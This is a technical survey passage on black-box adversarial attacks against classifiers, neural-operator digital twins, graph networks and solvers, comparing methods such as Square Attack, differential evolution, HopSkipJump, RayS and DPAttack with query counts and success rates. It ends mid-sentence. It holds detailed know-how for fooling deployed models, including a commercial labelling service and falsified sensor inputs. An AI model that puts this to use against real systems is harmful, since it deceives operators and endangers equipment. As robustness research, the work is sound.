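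Random search can also succeed where the gradient is misleading. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained to resist L∞ attacks, has a poor gradient for L2 attacks. With an L2 limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. To stay within the limit, Square Attack picks two squares, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed allowance in the other. SignHunter, another attack without true gradients, tried only the corners of a box that fits inside the L2 limit and reduced accuracy only to 94.9%.

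The theory is weaker than these results. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this type of random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but only for a smooth objective with no limit on the perturbation. The proof also requires independent signs within each square. With one sign per square, a gradient that alternates like a checkerboard cancels out over every 2-by-2 square, so the attack can't detect it. On a step function, the guarantee would be worthless even if it applied, because the gradient is already zero at the starting point.

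### When few proposals can succeed

The worked example is easy because half the corners are adversarial. If a share p of the proposals would succeed, random guessing takes 1/p queries on average. If a model errs only when 20 particular inputs are all at their upper limits, about one corner in a million is adversarial.

A search can beat blind guessing if the margin falls as the attack makes partial progress. If correcting any one of the 20 inputs lowers the margin slightly, an attack can repeatedly flip one at random and keep the change if it helps. Starting with ten inputs wrong, this takes about 60 queries. But if the margin stays the same until all 20 are correct, there is no way to tell which flips help, and the attack needs about a million guesses.

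Image classifiers usually return scores that reveal partial progress, but an attack still needs more queries when fewer wrong classes count as success. Square Attack needed a mean of 197 queries (median 24) to make Inception-v3 choose any of the 999 wrong classes, and a mean of 4,584 (median 2,859) to make it choose a particular one. The targeted attack still succeeded on every image within 100,000 queries, presumably because the chosen class's score could rise gradually.

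The choice of objective matters more in this case. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a margin objective for the chosen class used queries inefficiently, so they switched to cross-entropy. They suspected that the strongest competing class kept changing during the attack, which made successive perturbations tend to cancel out.

### Evolutionary search

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate inputs and uses the differences between them to decide how far to move. To lower a margin, it works like this:

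1. Spread the candidates over the perturbation set and query each one.
2. For each candidate, pick two others, r1 and r2, at random. Form a mutant, v = best + F·(r1 − r2), where "best" is the best candidate so far and F is a number such as 0.8.
3. Build a trial input by taking each value from the mutant with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the existing candidate. This step is called crossover.
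4. Clip the trial to the perturbation set and query it.
5. Replace the existing candidate if the trial has a lower margin.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a candidate is adversarial or the queries run out.

Suppose the population in the rounded example includes (0.42, 0.36), (0.55, 0.33) and (0.48, 0.23). All three have a margin of 0.15, so any of them can serve as the best. Taking the first as the best and F = 0.8, the mutant is

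(0.42, 0.36) + 0.8 × (0.07, 0.10) = (0.476, 0.44).

Clipping lowers x2 to 0.40, where the model is wrong. The equal scores did not indicate that x2 should rise. The attack succeeded because the candidates were far enough apart to produce a long step, and a different choice of r1 and r2 could have lowered x2 instead. As the candidates gather around a good point, the steps shrink because the differences between candidates do.

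Candidates can also describe a change instead of a complete input. In the one-pixel attack (Su et al., 2019), each candidate is a position in the image and a colour to put there. This suits differential evolution, which doesn't need a derivative with respect to the position.

Genetic algorithms rely more on recombining candidates. In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) started with 70 striped copies of an image. Their attack chose each parent as the best of a small random group, swapped a run of pixels between two parents, and altered the offspring with random squares, a technique borrowed from Square Attack. The best candidate always passed unchanged into the next generation.

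On Inception-v3 with ε = 12/255, this attack fooled the network on all 200 images, with a median of 22 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 95.5%, with a median of 32. At ε = 6/255, the two performed almost equally, with this attack succeeding on 99.5% of images with a median of 276 queries and Square Attack on 99.0% with a median of 263. Both attacks use the same stripes and squares, so these proposals probably account for more of their efficiency than the population does. A population does make it easy to evaluate many candidates in parallel.

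CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. After each round, it moves the centre towards the candidates with the best scores and stretches the distribution along directions that led to good scores. For Inception-v3, the full covariance matrix would have about 36 billion separate entries, so attacks change whole tiles of pixels together or use a simpler matrix. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison on Inception-v3, one version with the full matrix averaged 630 queries and failed on 0.8% of images. A version with a diagonal matrix, which adapts only the spread of each variable, averaged 424 queries and failed on 2.3%.

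Some evolutionary attacks try something quite different when small adjustments stop helping. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) evolves a single set of transparent shapes laid over an image, keeping a random change only if it improves the objective. The longer the attack goes without an improvement, the more likely it is to give the selected properties of a shape new random values instead of adjusting the current ones. After 14 failures in a row, it always picks new values.

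### Model-based search

Model-based methods use past queries to predict the result of the next one. BOBYQA (bound optimization by quadratic approximation), which Michael Powell published in 2009, approximates the objective near the best point so far with

m(p) = a + c·p + ½·pᵀMp,

where p is the displacement from that point. The number a sets the height, the vector c gives the slopes and the matrix M gives the curvature. The method then proceeds as follows:

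1. Query several points around the best one.
2. Choose a, c and M so that the formula matches the result at every queried point. If many choices fit, take the one whose M differs least from the previous M.
3. Find the displacement that makes the formula lowest inside the perturbation set and within a distance Δ, called the trust region, where the formula should still be accurate.
4. Query that point and add it to the set, dropping the point whose position is least useful for the fit.
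5. Adjust Δ according to how good the prediction was, refit the formula and repeat.

With M set to zero, the original worked example without rounding takes four queries. Δ is 0.067, a third of the width of the square. The margin is 0.10 at (0.5, 0.3), 0.233 at (0.567, 0.3) and 0.033 at (0.5, 0.367), so the slopes are 2 and −1. The lowest point in the trust region is about (0.44, 0.33), where the margin is −0.05.

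With rounding, the first three margins are all 0.15, because 0.367 is just below the threshold at 0.375. The fitted formula is therefore flat and gives no search direction. Shrinking the trust region, the usual response to poor progress, would make this worse.

A full quadratic in n variables has 1 + n + n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, which comes to 1,326 for 50 variables and 4,723,201 for a CIFAR-10 image. Determining them all would take one query per coefficient. BOBYQA can start with fewer queries, but it still has to store and update a matrix whose size grows with the square of n.

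Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, therefore worked on 50 variables at a time. Starting with a linear model took 51 queries per batch, and including the diagonal of M took 101. The quadratic version did no better in a trial on an MNIST image, so they kept the linear one. The resulting attack is close to gradient estimation, since c is an estimate of the slopes. But its first probes are much larger than those of a typical gradient estimate, and its steps usually reached a corner of the allowed range within five further queries.

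A budget of 3,000 queries, at about 56 per batch, doesn't cover all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image even once. The attack starts with pixels that differ most from their neighbours, which worked better than a random order. On larger images, it first changes big blocks of pixels together and then divides them into smaller ones.

### A comparison of five attacks

Ughi and colleagues had found BOBYQA strongest when the allowed change was small. They tested this more widely in a second paper, *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020). The five attacks were:

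- Square Attack.
- Parsimonious, which starts with every pixel value at −ε and switches groups of them to +ε when this helps.
- GenAttack, a genetic algorithm.
- Frank-Wolfe, which estimates gradients from random directions.
- BOBYQA.

Each attack had to make a ResNet-50 choose a particular wrong class. The researchers allowed 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet, and tested networks with and without adversarial training at several perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, they targeted all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images, giving 900 attacks at each size. The table gives success rates for the three strongest methods.

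| Network | ε | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square Attack did best on ordinary networks and Parsimonious on adversarially trained ones. Both search only corners, so that restriction alone doesn't explain the large difference between them on the adversarially trained ImageNet network. A defence that stops one corner search may be much less effective against another.

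BOBYQA's success rate fell the least as ε shrank. At the smallest ε on ImageNet, its final success rate was 1.42 times Square Attack's. But on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack still led at ε = 0.005, with 20% success, about one and a half times the rate of either of the other two attacks. In the earlier paper, which used a different CIFAR-10 network, BOBYQA had already overtaken Square Attack at ε = 0.02. The ε at which a model-based attack becomes worthwhile evidently depends on the network.

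GenAttack was almost always the weakest attack. Frank-Wolfe was competitive only on CIFAR-10 with very small perturbations. On the ordinary ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, Square Attack's success rate was 1.66 times as high.

Ughi and colleagues also limited the attacks to the 1,000 pixels that differed most from their neighbours. Square Attack then had to change single pixels, so it lost the advantage of using squares. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack matched Parsimonious at large values of ε and did worse at 0.05, while BOBYQA did best at the smallest values. On ImageNet, no attack succeeded within 15,000 queries.

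### Neural operators for a heat exchanger

The evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) tested neural operators in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. A neural operator is a network that learns to map the conditions of a physical system, such as the heat along a wall, to a full solution of its equations. It can replace a slow simulation in a digital twin, which is a running model of real equipment.

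Their four models predicted the flow through a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. The 102 inputs were the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat at 100 points along a wall. The models predicted pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 locations. The researchers trained the models on simulated data, and each had an error of about 1.5% or less on unaltered test inputs.

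The attacker could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with values no more than one standard deviation from their training averages. An attack succeeded if the output changed by more than 30%, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the original output. The threat is that someone falsifies the sensor readings while the real equipment is unchanged. A successful attack doesn't show that the model computes the wrong flow for the altered inputs, because a perfect simulator's output would change too.

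Each differential evolution (DE) candidate consisted of input positions to change and their replacement values. The population had 40 candidates when changing one input and 400 when changing ten, and evolved for up to 150 generations, so an attack could take about 6,000 queries for one input and 60,000 for ten. A final adjustment of the values used L-BFGS-B, which needs gradients and must estimate them if only queries are available. PGD took 100 steps of 0.01 standard deviations each, with random restarts. The table gives the success rates of PGD and DE.

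| Model | 1 input: PGD / DE | 3 inputs: PGD / DE | 5 inputs: PGD / DE | 10 inputs: PGD / DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0% / 12% | 10% / 16% | 10% / 30% | 36% / 36% |
| NOMAD | 16% / 12% | 30% / 22% | 44% / 50% | 82% / 66% |
| POD-DeepONet | 6% / 34% | 0% / 34% | 6% / 34% | 6% / 34% |
| S-DeepONet | 8% / 26% | 6% / 94% | 22% / 100% | 44% / 100% |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 attacks per entry, so small gaps, such as the one between NOMAD's 44% and 50%, could be due to chance. In a larger test on 310 cases, differential evolution succeeded in 24.5% to 29.6% of attacks against POD-DeepONet, somewhat below the table's 34%.

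PGD worked best on NOMAD, whose gradients Roy and colleagues describe as smooth. They attribute PGD's failure on POD-DeepONet to near-flat gradients. POD-DeepONet builds its output from 32 fixed patterns per field, and its gradient is practically zero for all 100 wall inputs. To measure how concentrated sensitivity is among the inputs, they computed (Σs)²/Σs², where s is the sensitivity of the output to each input. This value is 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all matter equally. It was 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for the other two models.

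All successful one-input attacks on POD-DeepONet changed the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid. Differential evolution only needed to find these inputs and try large changes to them. Altering more inputs added little, so the attack's success rate stayed at 34%.

But the comparison probably understates how much the gradient can help. If PGD used sign steps, 100 steps of 0.01 could move an input by at most one standard deviation, half the width of the allowed range. Steps proportional to a very small gradient would move it even less. Against POD-DeepONet, random changes to ten inputs, with 50 tries per case, succeeded on 8.7% of cases, compared with 6% for PGD. PGD needs to be tested with a better step size before its low success rate can be attributed to the model.

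S-DeepONet reads the wall inputs in order, and the last few affect its output most. Among the wall inputs, differential evolution chose those with larger gradients more often (correlation 0.99). The gradient thus showed which inputs to change, even though PGD succeeded on only 6% of the three-input attacks.

Differential evolution took from 30 seconds to 5 minutes per attack, while PGD took about 4 or 5 seconds on three of the models and 52 seconds on S-DeepONet. Roy and colleagues showed convincingly that differential evolution can find damaging changes using only queries, but not that a well-tuned PGD attack with the same computing time would miss them.

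### Matching the search to the target

Square Attack is a sensible first choice for an image network if the allowed change is large enough that many corners of the allowed region fool the network. It changes square patches because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, so it has no obvious advantage on a table of unrelated measurements. Differential evolution suits models where a few inputs have large effects but the attacker doesn't know which ones. It can also search over positions and numerical values together. Other direct searches can choose among discrete changes, such as which edges to change in a graph.

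Model-based search is more attractive when the allowed change is small, because a simple formula is then more likely to describe the attacked model accurately. The search needs either few variables or a good way to group them. On adversarially trained image networks, Parsimonious's systematic switching did better than random squares.

All of these methods fail in much the same way on a large flat region. Square Attack rejects any proposal that doesn't improve the margin, so it keeps returning to the same point. If causing an error requires changing two squares and neither change helps by itself, the attack discards the first change before it can try the second. Accepting ties would let it move, but it would have no information about which direction to go. Differential evolution and CMA-ES have no better candidates to favour, and BOBYQA fits a flat function.

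Longer steps help only if they reach the edge of the region. If one proposal in 10,000 would succeed, 10,000 independent proposals have a 37% chance of all failing. An attacker who can read the model's code may be able to find the edge directly. In the worked example, the attacker could tell from the rounding rule that the answer can change when x2 passes 0.375, but could not learn this from queries in the flat part of the square.

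## How can a model be attacked through its final decisions alone?

With label access, an attacker sees an output that is constant around most inputs, even if the model is smooth. If a service returns only "cat" for a photograph, it will return "cat" for almost any slightly altered copy too. A gradient estimate made from nearby queries is then zero, and a random search has no basis for choosing between proposals. In the worked example, the unrounded linear model's margin falls at every step of the PGD attack, but its label changes only once. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting objective as a step function, which neither PGD nor finite differences can minimize. As with rounding, smoothing helps only if some probes cross the decision boundary, the border between right and wrong answers.

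Most attacks of this kind therefore start with an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the model's answer wrong. The attack succeeds if the final input is within ε of the original.

### Finding the boundary

In the rounded version of the worked example, the model classifies the original input, (0.5, 0.3), correctly. It rounds (0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 1.0), where the margin is −0.60, so it misclassifies that input. Binary search finds where the answer changes between these two inputs. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different answers, and repeats.

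The model is wrong at the first two midpoints, x2 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.45. The third midpoint, 0.375, is the rounding threshold, and it remains one end of the interval whichever answer the model gives. Ten queries shrink the interval's width from 0.6 to 0.0006. The attack then has an adversarial example about 0.075 from the original, within the limit of 0.1. The flat region around the original didn't stop the attack, because the attack started outside it.

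A starting point is usually easy to find. The attacker can try random noise if any wrong class is acceptable, or use any image of the target class if the attack requires a specific one. The direction in the example was lucky, however, because no adversarial example is closer to the original than 0.075. From a typical starting image, binary search ends at a boundary point that looks nothing like the original. The attacks below differ mainly in how they find a better direction.

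### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work on large image networks without a substitute model. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a random step whose length is a small fraction of the current distance to the original.
2. Adjust the new point so that it is as far from the original as before, which makes the step purely sideways.
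3. Move slightly towards the original.
4. Query the model, and return to the previous point if the answer is right.

If the boundary is almost flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the model's answer wrong. The attack checks this share and shortens the sideways step when the share is well below half. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way and stops when that step is close to zero.

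The Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image on a ResNet-50, while Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. But the Boundary Attack made smaller changes, with a median squared change per input value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the gradient attack. Cheng and colleagues attribute that result to poor tuning of the gradient attack. When they tuned it for each image, its average L2 distance was 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack, although they stopped the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries.

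### From directions to distances

Cheng and colleagues replaced the random walk with an ordinary optimization problem. For a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model gets x + λ·θ/|θ| wrong.

The attack searches for the direction with the smallest g. Unlike a label, g is a distance that usually varies gradually as the direction changes. The table shows this for the rounded worked example.

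| Direction (x1, x2) | Distance g |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.106 |
| (1, 2) | 0.084 |
| (0, 1) | 0.075 |

The model's output is constant near the original input, but g changes smoothly as the direction approaches the best one. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of g by sampling random directions, as NES does for the margin.

However, computing each value of g takes several queries. For the first direction, the attack moves outwards from the original in small steps until the model's decision changes, then uses binary search to locate the boundary. Later directions differ only slightly, so the attack starts from the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. Each gradient estimate averages 20 random directions, so one step can take hundreds of queries.

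On MNIST, this attack reached an average L2 distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, however, the Boundary Attack ended at a smaller distance, 0.212 compared with 0.230.

A later version, Sign-OPT, records only whether g rises or falls in each random direction, which takes one query at the current distance. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster-converging version of this approach that outperformed 13 earlier attacks. A variant also uses gradients from substitute models.

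### Estimating which way the boundary faces

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, from labels alone. At a point z on the boundary, the attack draws B random vectors u of length 1 and computes

v = (1/B) · Σ φ_i·u_i,

where φ_i is +1 if the model is wrong at z + δu_i and −1 if it is right. If the boundary is flat, the sideways parts of the vectors tend to cancel, and the parts that point towards the wrong answers add up. The Boundary Attack discards a step that produces a right answer, but here a right answer is as informative as a wrong one.

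Using labels instead of scores makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. For a flat boundary, d input values and B queries, the estimate's cosine with the true normal is about √(B/(B + πd/2)). With 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.14, about the same as the 0.13 from 50 pairs of score queries. Many of the extra queries that a label-only attack needs are spent finding the boundary again after every step.

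Each round of HopSkipJump has three parts:

1. Use binary search towards the original to reach the boundary, stopping just on the wrong side.
2. Estimate the normal, using 100 queries at first and more in later rounds.
3. Step along the estimate, away from the right answers. In round t, the step starts at the current distance divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the model is wrong.

For an L∞ limit, the attack steps along the sign of the estimate, as PGD does.

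In the rounded example, the boundary point is (0.5, 0.375). The model misclassifies small probes that raise x2 and correctly classifies those that lower it, however they change x1. The estimate therefore points along x2, which is correct even though the margin has no useful derivative there.

SurFree (2021) searches one random two-dimensional slice of the input space at a time for a boundary point closer to the original, without estimating the boundary's normal. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) groups SurFree with several other attacks that use the boundary's geometry to shorten the search.

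### Searching over signs

For L∞ attacks, *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only the directions that point to corners of the perturbation set. Each direction is a list of plus and minus signs, one per input value. The attack starts with all pluses and tries flipping the whole list, then each half, then each quarter and so on, keeping a flip if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction.

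Before measuring a new direction, RayS queries the model once along it, at the shortest distance found so far. If the model classifies that point correctly, the attack drops the direction without a binary search. The table shows the attack's steps on the rounded example, with distances in L∞.

| Direction | Answer at the best distance so far | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | wrong, at the edge of the legal range | 0.125 |
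| (+1, −1) | right | not measured |
| (−1, +1) | wrong | 0.075 |

RayS has no step size or probe size to tune, and it doesn't depend on a loss function, which can be an advantage even over attacks with full access to the model. Chen and Gu tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation, which had seemed to make the network very robust. The network was 75.3% accurate under 100 steps of PGD but only 46.9% accurate under RayS with up to 40,000 queries per image. PGD was still stronger against a network with standard adversarial training, reducing accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 54.0% for RayS.

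### Trees, forests and masked gradients

These attacks suit non-differentiable models because they use neither derivatives nor small differences in scores. They are also unaffected by defences that alter the scores but not the labels. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. The one-step gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on MNIST with a median squared change of 0.0042 per pixel, slightly more than the 0.0036 it needed on an ordinary network.

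Cheng and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One model separated two classes of simulated particle collisions in the HIGGS data set. The other recognised MNIST digits with 98.09% accuracy. The table gives the average L2 distance of the adversarial examples, with the average number of queries in brackets.

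| Data | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.346 (4,229) | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.170 (29,598) |
| MNIST | 0.611 (5,125) | 0.558 (11,858) | 0.551 (32,230) |

On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries barely reduced the average distance. The same attack's best average distance on a convolutional MNIST network was 1.011, so the trees offered no extra protection. Cheng and colleagues ran no other attack on the trees, so these results don't show how close the distances are to the smallest possible.

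Chen and colleagues built a target with two discontinuous parts. It turned every MNIST pixel into 0 or 1, then classified the result with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many separately trained trees. With the pixel threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. With the threshold at 0.1, HopSkipJump got within a distance of 3 on about 96% of images in 1,000 queries, because a small change is enough to switch on a black pixel.

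### Jagged boundaries and random answers

The attacks' convergence proofs mostly don't cover such models. Cheng and colleagues' main theorem assumes g has a gradient that changes gradually with direction. The proof for HopSkipJump assumes that the margin is twice differentiable, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary and that the attacker knows this gradient. A separate theorem shows that the average label-based estimate approaches the correct direction as the probes shrink, but it also assumes a smooth margin. Decision trees generally violate these conditions. Even on a smooth model, the proofs guarantee only that the attack reaches a point where small changes of direction no longer help, which may not be the closest adversarial example.

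Chen and Gu's guarantee for the basic version of RayS does not require smoothness, but it is weaker. Given enough queries, the attack ends with a direction that no single sign flip can improve.

In the rounded example, g rises gradually from 0.075 to 0.146 as the direction turns from straight up towards larger x1. Just beyond 59 degrees from vertical, past a corner of the boundary, x1 rounds up to 0.75 before x2 reaches its threshold, and the model is right at every distance in those directions. A gradient estimate that compares directions on either side of this jump is useless.

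A line from the original input can also cross the boundary more than once. Along (+1, +1), the model is wrong only where both values have risen by between 0.075 and 0.125. If RayS tested this direction at a larger distance, the model would answer correctly and RayS would drop the direction, even though its nearest error is as close as the nearest in any other direction. Binary search finds one crossing, but not necessarily the nearest. Cheng and colleagues' initial outward search is less likely to miss the nearest crossing if its steps are small enough.

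If a model's output is random, a single misleading answer can also ruin a binary search. Suppose the first query in the ten-query search, at x2 = 0.6, had by chance returned the right class. The search would have continued between 0.6 and 0.9 and reported a distance of 0.30 instead of 0.075.

HopSkipJump became unstable against region-based classification, a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. Chen and colleagues fixed this by ending the binary search earlier, with a tolerance of 0.01. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded on 82% of MNIST images at an L∞ limit of 0.3, and it converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary models. However, a model whose answers are more random near the boundary could require many repeated queries.

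### From a million queries to a few dozen

Query counts are comparable only if the attacks have the same goal and distance measure. Chen and colleagues ran the three earliest attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs, counting any wrong class as a success. The table gives the median L2 distance after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
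|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 2.30 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 colour steps out of 255. HopSkipJump got closer in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. Cheng and colleagues' attack fell behind the Boundary Attack in the longest runs, so the advantage they had reported did not hold here.

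*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best recent comparison of L∞ attacks. Its attack, DPAttack, makes two main changes to RayS. It chooses its first direction using the image's own mix of coarse and fine patterns, which takes no queries. In a test on a ResNet-50, the boundary lay at a median L∞ distance of 0.069 along this direction, compared with 0.533 along RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then flips groups of neighbouring values that share a sign, whereas RayS flips fixed blocks that can cut across these groups.

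The table gives success rates against a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05. As before, any wrong class counts as a success. ADBA is an earlier successor to RayS that compares two directions without precisely measuring the distance along either one. The DPAttack figures are for the version that adapts its pattern size to each image.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Median queries when successful |
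|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 149 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

The medians are for the 5,000-query limit. The RayS median is close to the 296 that Chen and Gu reported for the same type of network and the same ε, which makes the fall to 39 credible.

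The HopSkipJump figures are more doubtful. Chen and Gu also found a low success rate of 19.9% within 10,000 queries. But when Chen and colleagues tested their own attack on a ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so the attack must have met a limit of 0.05 on at least half of the images. RayS may therefore have saved fewer queries over HopSkipJump than the later comparisons suggest.

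DPAttack also changed the top label on every image tested with Google's commercial image-labelling service, using 19 queries on average at ε = 0.05. Its advantage is much smaller on robust networks. With a limit of 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images and RayS on 44.5%.

Targeted attacks still need many more queries than untargeted ones, partly because most sign directions never reach the chosen class. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, RayS never succeeded in a targeted attack in 5,000 queries, even with ε = 0.2, or 51 colour steps.

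GuidedRay, an attack published in September 2026, starts with a reference image of the target class. It alters this image at random, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours, and checks whether each value is higher or lower than in the original photograph. This gives a sign direction, which the attack tests with one query. Once a direction reaches the target class, the attack switches to RayS's search.

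With 5,000 queries and one reference image, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump. Using 30 reference images raised GuidedRay's success rate to 77.4%. When any wrong class counted as a success and ε was 0.03, GuidedRay and RayS both succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries.

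## How are graphs, solvers and game-playing programs attacked?

Links in a citation network, moves in Go and words in a text are discrete, so attacks have to choose among whole changes and can usually make only a few. Some targets also run a search. A route-finding program searches for the shortest route, for example, and a Go program searches many moves ahead. These searches seldom have a useful derivative, which makes the programs harder to attack.

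### Changing the edges of a graph

A graph convolutional network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so changing a node's edges can change its predicted class. Yang and Long (2021), in *Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks*, attacked these networks using only the class probabilities they return. The attacker picks a target node and adds or removes a fixed number, Δ, of its edges. The objective is a margin, the probability of the class the network first predicted minus that of the next most probable class.

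The attack repeats four steps:

1. A derivative-free optimizer proposes a list of edges to change.
2. The attack checks the list. If it names an edge twice or links the target node to itself, the optimizer has to propose another.
3. The attack changes those edges, queries the network and computes the objective.
4. It reports the value back to the optimizer and restores the original graph.

Each iteration tries three lists and keeps the best, so 100 iterations take about 300 queries. Because the optimizer handles only lists and objective values, an attacker can replace it without changing anything else. Yang and Long used an optimizer from Nevergrad, an open-source library from Facebook.

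Yang and Long encoded an attack as a list of Δ numbers, each giving the position of one edge to change. A graph of N nodes then has N^Δ possible lists. For Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers, that is about 10^17 for five changes, and only about one random list in 180 breaks the rules. A more obvious encoding uses one bit for every other node, with a 1 meaning "change the edge to this node". That gives about 2^N possible lists, or roughly 10^815 for Cora, and a random list would change about 1,350 edges, when the limit might be five.

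The new encoding stops the optimizer from wasting nearly all its proposals on forbidden changes. It doesn't make the real problem smaller, since there are about 10^15 ways to choose five edges under either encoding. Every proposal also changes exactly Δ edges, so a single run can't show that fewer would have been enough. The position numbers are arbitrary labels, and papers 17 and 18 may have nothing in common, so an optimizer gains little by moving gradually from one number to the next.

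This may explain why the choice of optimizer mattered so little in Yang and Long's only comparison. They ran five optimizers on a single Cora node, with five edge changes and 100 iterations, and all five produced the intended wrong class. Two optimizers designed for discrete choices reached final margins of −0.75 and −0.70. Random search and a simple evolutionary method both reached −0.67, and differential evolution reached −0.65. A test on one node can't establish a ranking. Yang and Long continued with the optimizer that reached −0.70, because the one that reached −0.75 often proposed forbidden changes.

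They then attacked 50 nodes, again with five changes each.

| Iterations | Queries per node (approx.) | Success rate | Time for all 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 68% | 3 min 39 s |
| 25 | 75 | 82% | 5 min 28 s |
| 50 | 150 | 80% | 10 min 30 s |
| 100 | 300 | 94% | 18 min 37 s |
| 200 | 600 | 94% | 33 min 35 s |

These rates come from a harder test than usual, because the owner retrains the network on the altered graph after the attacker has searched against the original network. The attack succeeds only if the retrained network's output has changed. About 30 queries were enough for two thirds of the nodes, which suggests that harmful changes are common. If so, random search might also have done well on all 50 nodes, but Yang and Long tried it on only one.

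Changing edges was much more effective than changing the nodes' features. With two changes per node, the success rates were 60% for edges and 10% for features. With ten changes per node, they rose to 98% and 30%.

Yang and Long mainly compared their attack with Nettack, an earlier attack that trains a stand-in network, greedily chooses changes to fool it, and then applies them to the real target. They attacked 30 nodes at a time on three data sets, with and without defences, and repeated each test five times. Their attack had the higher average success rate in 33 of 36 comparisons. With eight changes and no defence, it succeeded on 95.3% of Cora nodes, compared with 85.3% for Nettack. On Citeseer, another citation network, the rates were 98.0% and 74.0%. Some other gaps were much smaller than the variation between repeats. For example, against a defence that removes links between dissimilar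 nodes, the rates on Cora were 80.0% and 79.3%.

Nettack is much faster and makes no queries to the target while choosing its changes, whereas Yang and Long's attack used about 300 per node. The results show that queries help, but not that derivative-free search is better than using a gradient. The network is differentiable and only the edges are discrete, so an attacker with the weights could compute gradients by letting the edges take fractional values, as Geisler and colleagues did with NeuroSAT. Yang and Long's attack would run unchanged on a model that isn't differentiable, but these experiments don't show how well it would do.

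### Changes that cannot worsen the best answer

A combinatorial solver looks for the best of a huge but finite number of options, such as the shortest route through 100 cities. Attacks on large problems are hard to judge because often nobody knows the best answer. If a solver returns a longer route after an attacker has altered the map, the shortest route on the new map may also be longer.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, avoided this difficulty by allowing only changes that can't worsen the best possible answer. Let c be the cost of the solver's answer and c* the lowest possible cost, with primes for the altered problem. Then

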